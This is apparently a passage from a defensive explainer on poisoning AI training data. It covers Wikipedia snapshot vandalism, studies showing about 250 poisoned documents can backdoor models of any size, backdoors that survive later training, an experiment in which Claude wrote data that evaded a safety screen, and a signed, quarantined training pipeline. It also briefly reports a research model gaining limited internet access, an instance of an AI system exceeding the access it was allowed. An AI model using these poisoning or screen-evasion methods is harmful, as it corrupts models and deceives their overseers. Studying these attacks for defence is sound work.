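Wikipedia changes constantly, so a list of permanent hashes would not suit it. It publishes regular snapshots, which many developers use for training. If someone makes a harmful edit just before a snapshot, the edit remains in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the website minutes later. Without accounting for bans and limits on editing, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get harmful edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way.

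Their most thorough remedy is to hold each snapshot for a while and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that a five-minute wait would catch 50% of vandalism and a one-day wait would catch 90%. These figures are based on edits that somebody eventually reversed, so a subtle change that no editor noticed would survive the wait and not appear in the estimate.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

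A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Earlier studies of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the data. Larger models train on more data, so under that assumption an attacker would need more poisoned documents to attack them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of the eight combinations of model and data with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents,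 and ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. A hundred documents were not enough. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

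The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares this number of documents with the number of the same length needed to fill 0.1% of each corpus, a share used in earlier research.

| Training corpus | 250 documents as a share of the tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens, for the 600-million-parameter model | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens, for the 13-billion-parameter model | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
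| 15 trillion tokens, as an example of a much larger corpus | 0.0000028% | 8.9 million |

The last row is a calculation, since Souly and colleagues did not test a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. If 250 poisoned documents were still enough at that scale, random inspection would be a weak defence. Reviewers who read a million documents at random from a corpus of 15 billion would have a 1.7% chance of seeing even one of the 250.

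The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They taught models to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

The pretraining results concern a simple behaviour, writing gibberish, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

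The researchers also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. Anthropic argues that real attackers find this step harder than writing enough documents. Expired domains make the step easier when a dataset is a list of web addresses, but it would be a mistake to combine the $60 estimate with the figure of 250 documents, because the first is mostly about images and the second is about text. A developer may also filter out poisoned images or text before training.

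### What later training and screening can miss

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether backdoors survive later training. The researchers poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models. In the largest model, it appeared at least once in 32 attempts on about 93% of test prompts with one type of trigger and about 11% with another.

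Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models scored 58.5% on general tasks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the training text, or about 100 million tokens, far more than the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. But the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. This suggests that a small amount of poisoned text can train a model to do something worse than produce gibberish, though much less reliably.

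*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for models of up to 8 billion parameters. Clean preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor planted during earlier fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' backdoors may have survived because the training stages differed, but the triggers and behaviours differed too. Until researchers can predict which backdoors will survive, developers shouldn't rely on later training to remove them.

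Screening data before training is also unreliable. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude to write data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could repeatedly test its data against the screen, and it succeeded after enough attempts. An outside attacker would find this harder without seeing the screen's results, so a lab has good reason to keep them private and to limit how often a supplier can resubmit rejected data.

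Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that adding clean, contrasting examples to poisoned data could create a backdoor in small models, even when the poisoned data did little by itself. Developers who test each supplier's data separately could miss such a backdoor, so they should also test a model trained on the final mixture.

### Models that learn from their users

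Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Tay hadn't learned all of these messages, since some came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed.

Tay's failure was obvious because it happened in public. Poisoned feedback can be much harder to notice. Cursor has to guard against it with Composer, the coding model it retrains on users' sessions. Each retraining cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could complete up to 33 a week.

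Suppose Cursor discovered that somebody had poisoned its feedback a week earlier. It would have to go back to the last version of the model from before the attack and repeat the week's training without the bad records. It could do that only if it had kept the old versions and knew which sessions went into each. But keeping the sessions means storing more customer code that a thief could steal. A fixed retention period, perhaps 30 days, would let Cursor undo recent poisoning without keeping everything indefinitely.

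A developer can also limit how much feedback it accepts from each account. If a training cycle uses a million interactions and the limit is 20 per account, an attacker with 100 accounts can supply 2,000. That is only 0.2% of the total, but Hillel and colleagues changed small models' behaviour with hundreds of interactions, and Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. The developer should therefore base the limit on how many bad examples a group of accounts could supply.

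With a limit of one interaction per account, the same attacker could supply only 100 interactions. But distillers have run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so a developer would also need to detect linked accounts and count them as one. This would sometimes group employees of the same company together. That mistake is fairly harmless for training feedback, because the employees can still use the product even if the developer ignores some of their reactions.

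### A protected training connection

Suppose the law firm retrains its contract model each month on the university's contracts, some legal websites and its lawyers' corrections. It can separate the program that collects outside data from the machines that train the model.

1. A collector downloads new material into a quarantine store. It has no access to the training store.
2. Automated tests and a reviewer check the new material.
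3. A separate service copies the approved files into a read-only snapshot and signs it.
4. The training machines reach the snapshot through a private network.
5. Each training run receives its own short-lived identity, which can read only that snapshot.
6. The firm tests the new model before release and keeps the old one in case it has to go back.

This order of inspection and signing follows the NSA's May 2025 guidance. A corrected contract goes into next month's snapshot, and the old snapshot stays unchanged.

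#### Checking the new material

The tests should compare the new material with the previous snapshot and flag the differences. A reviewer can't read every contract, but can start with websites that have changed owner, a source that has suddenly doubled in size or a phrase that now appears in hundreds of documents. This is more likely to reveal poisoning than reading a random sample. The firm should also train a small model on the proposed mixture and test its behaviour, although it can't try every possible trigger.

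Lawyers' corrections need the same checks. The firm knows who made each one, so it can ask a second lawyer to approve any correction that would change how the model treats a whole type of contract. This review takes a small firm only a few minutes a week, though it would be impractical for a public product with a million users.

#### Signing the snapshot

To sign the snapshot, the service hashes each file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key. Before training, the machines check the signature and hash the files again. If someone has changed, removed or added a file, the snapshot will not match the manifest, and the run should stop.

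Hashing even a large dataset takes little time. A machine that reads a gigabyte a second could hash 38 terabytes in about 10.6 hours, and 100 machines could do it in just over six minutes. The private key must stay off the training machines. Otherwise, an intruder there could alter the files and sign a new manifest, much as the attacker in October used LiteLLM's release process to sign a malicious package.

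#### Connecting the training machines

The snapshot's storage should refuse requests from the public internet, so that a leaked link or token doesn't work there. On Azure, a private virtual network is also more practical than a list of approved network addresses when the storage and the training machines are in the same region. Requests between them use private addresses, so a signed link restricted to a public address will fail.

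The firm can use workload identity federation to give each run one-hour tokens, and mutual TLS to secure the connection. A three-week run will need about 500 tokens, but software can renew them automatically. The identity should stop working when the run ends. An intruder on a training machine could read the current snapshot during the run, but could not alter the data for the next run.

The training machines also need a block on outgoing connections, because a private path to the data doesn't stop an intruder from sending a copy elsewhere. OpenAI applies a strict version of this rule. In September 2026, it paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access.

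The rule's main purpose is to contain the models, but it also prevents web pages from changing what a model learns partway through a training run. It doesn't protect against poisoned pages already saved in the lab's own copy of the web. It also makes it harder to train a model to browse the web. The model can get some of its practice on recorded websites, which the lab can inspect first, but they don't respond to unexpected actions as a live site would.

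#### Going back to an earlier model

To recover from poisoning, the firm needs a record of which data snapshot each model was trained on. If it learns in June that a website was poisoned in March, it can find every model trained on the site, return to February's model and retrain without those pages. It should practise this once beforehand, because an old model may not work with newer software. Keeping old models costs little compared with training them, but each may have memorised confidential text, so the firm has to protect them as carefully as the current one.

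### Fresh data or reviewed data

For a model that a developer retrains every month, a one-day wait has little downside and gives Wikipedia's editors time to remove most of the vandalism they will eventually catch. A one-week wait would allow more time for review. A model trained on the first of the month would then have no data from the previous week, but few uses of a contract model depend on it.

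The trade-off is much harder for Composer. Feedback held for a day would be almost five versions out of date. It may be little help in improving the current version, which may already have stopped making the mistakes users disliked. Cursor could instead train on the feedback immediately and release each new version to a small group of users first. This would limit how many people a poisoned version reached, but it would not reveal a backdoor if nobody in the group used the trigger.

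Developers can also treat removals differently from additions. If the university discovers that 200 contracts contain personal details, the law firm should exclude them from the next run without waiting for the monthly review. Someone still has to confirm that the request came from the university, because an attacker could otherwise distort the model by having accurate documents removed.

Retrieval avoids much of this conflict. On the day a court issues a ruling, the law firm can have one lawyer check it and then add it to the document store, and the assistant can use it that afternoon. The ruling can then go through quarantine with the rest of the month's material before it affects the model's weights.
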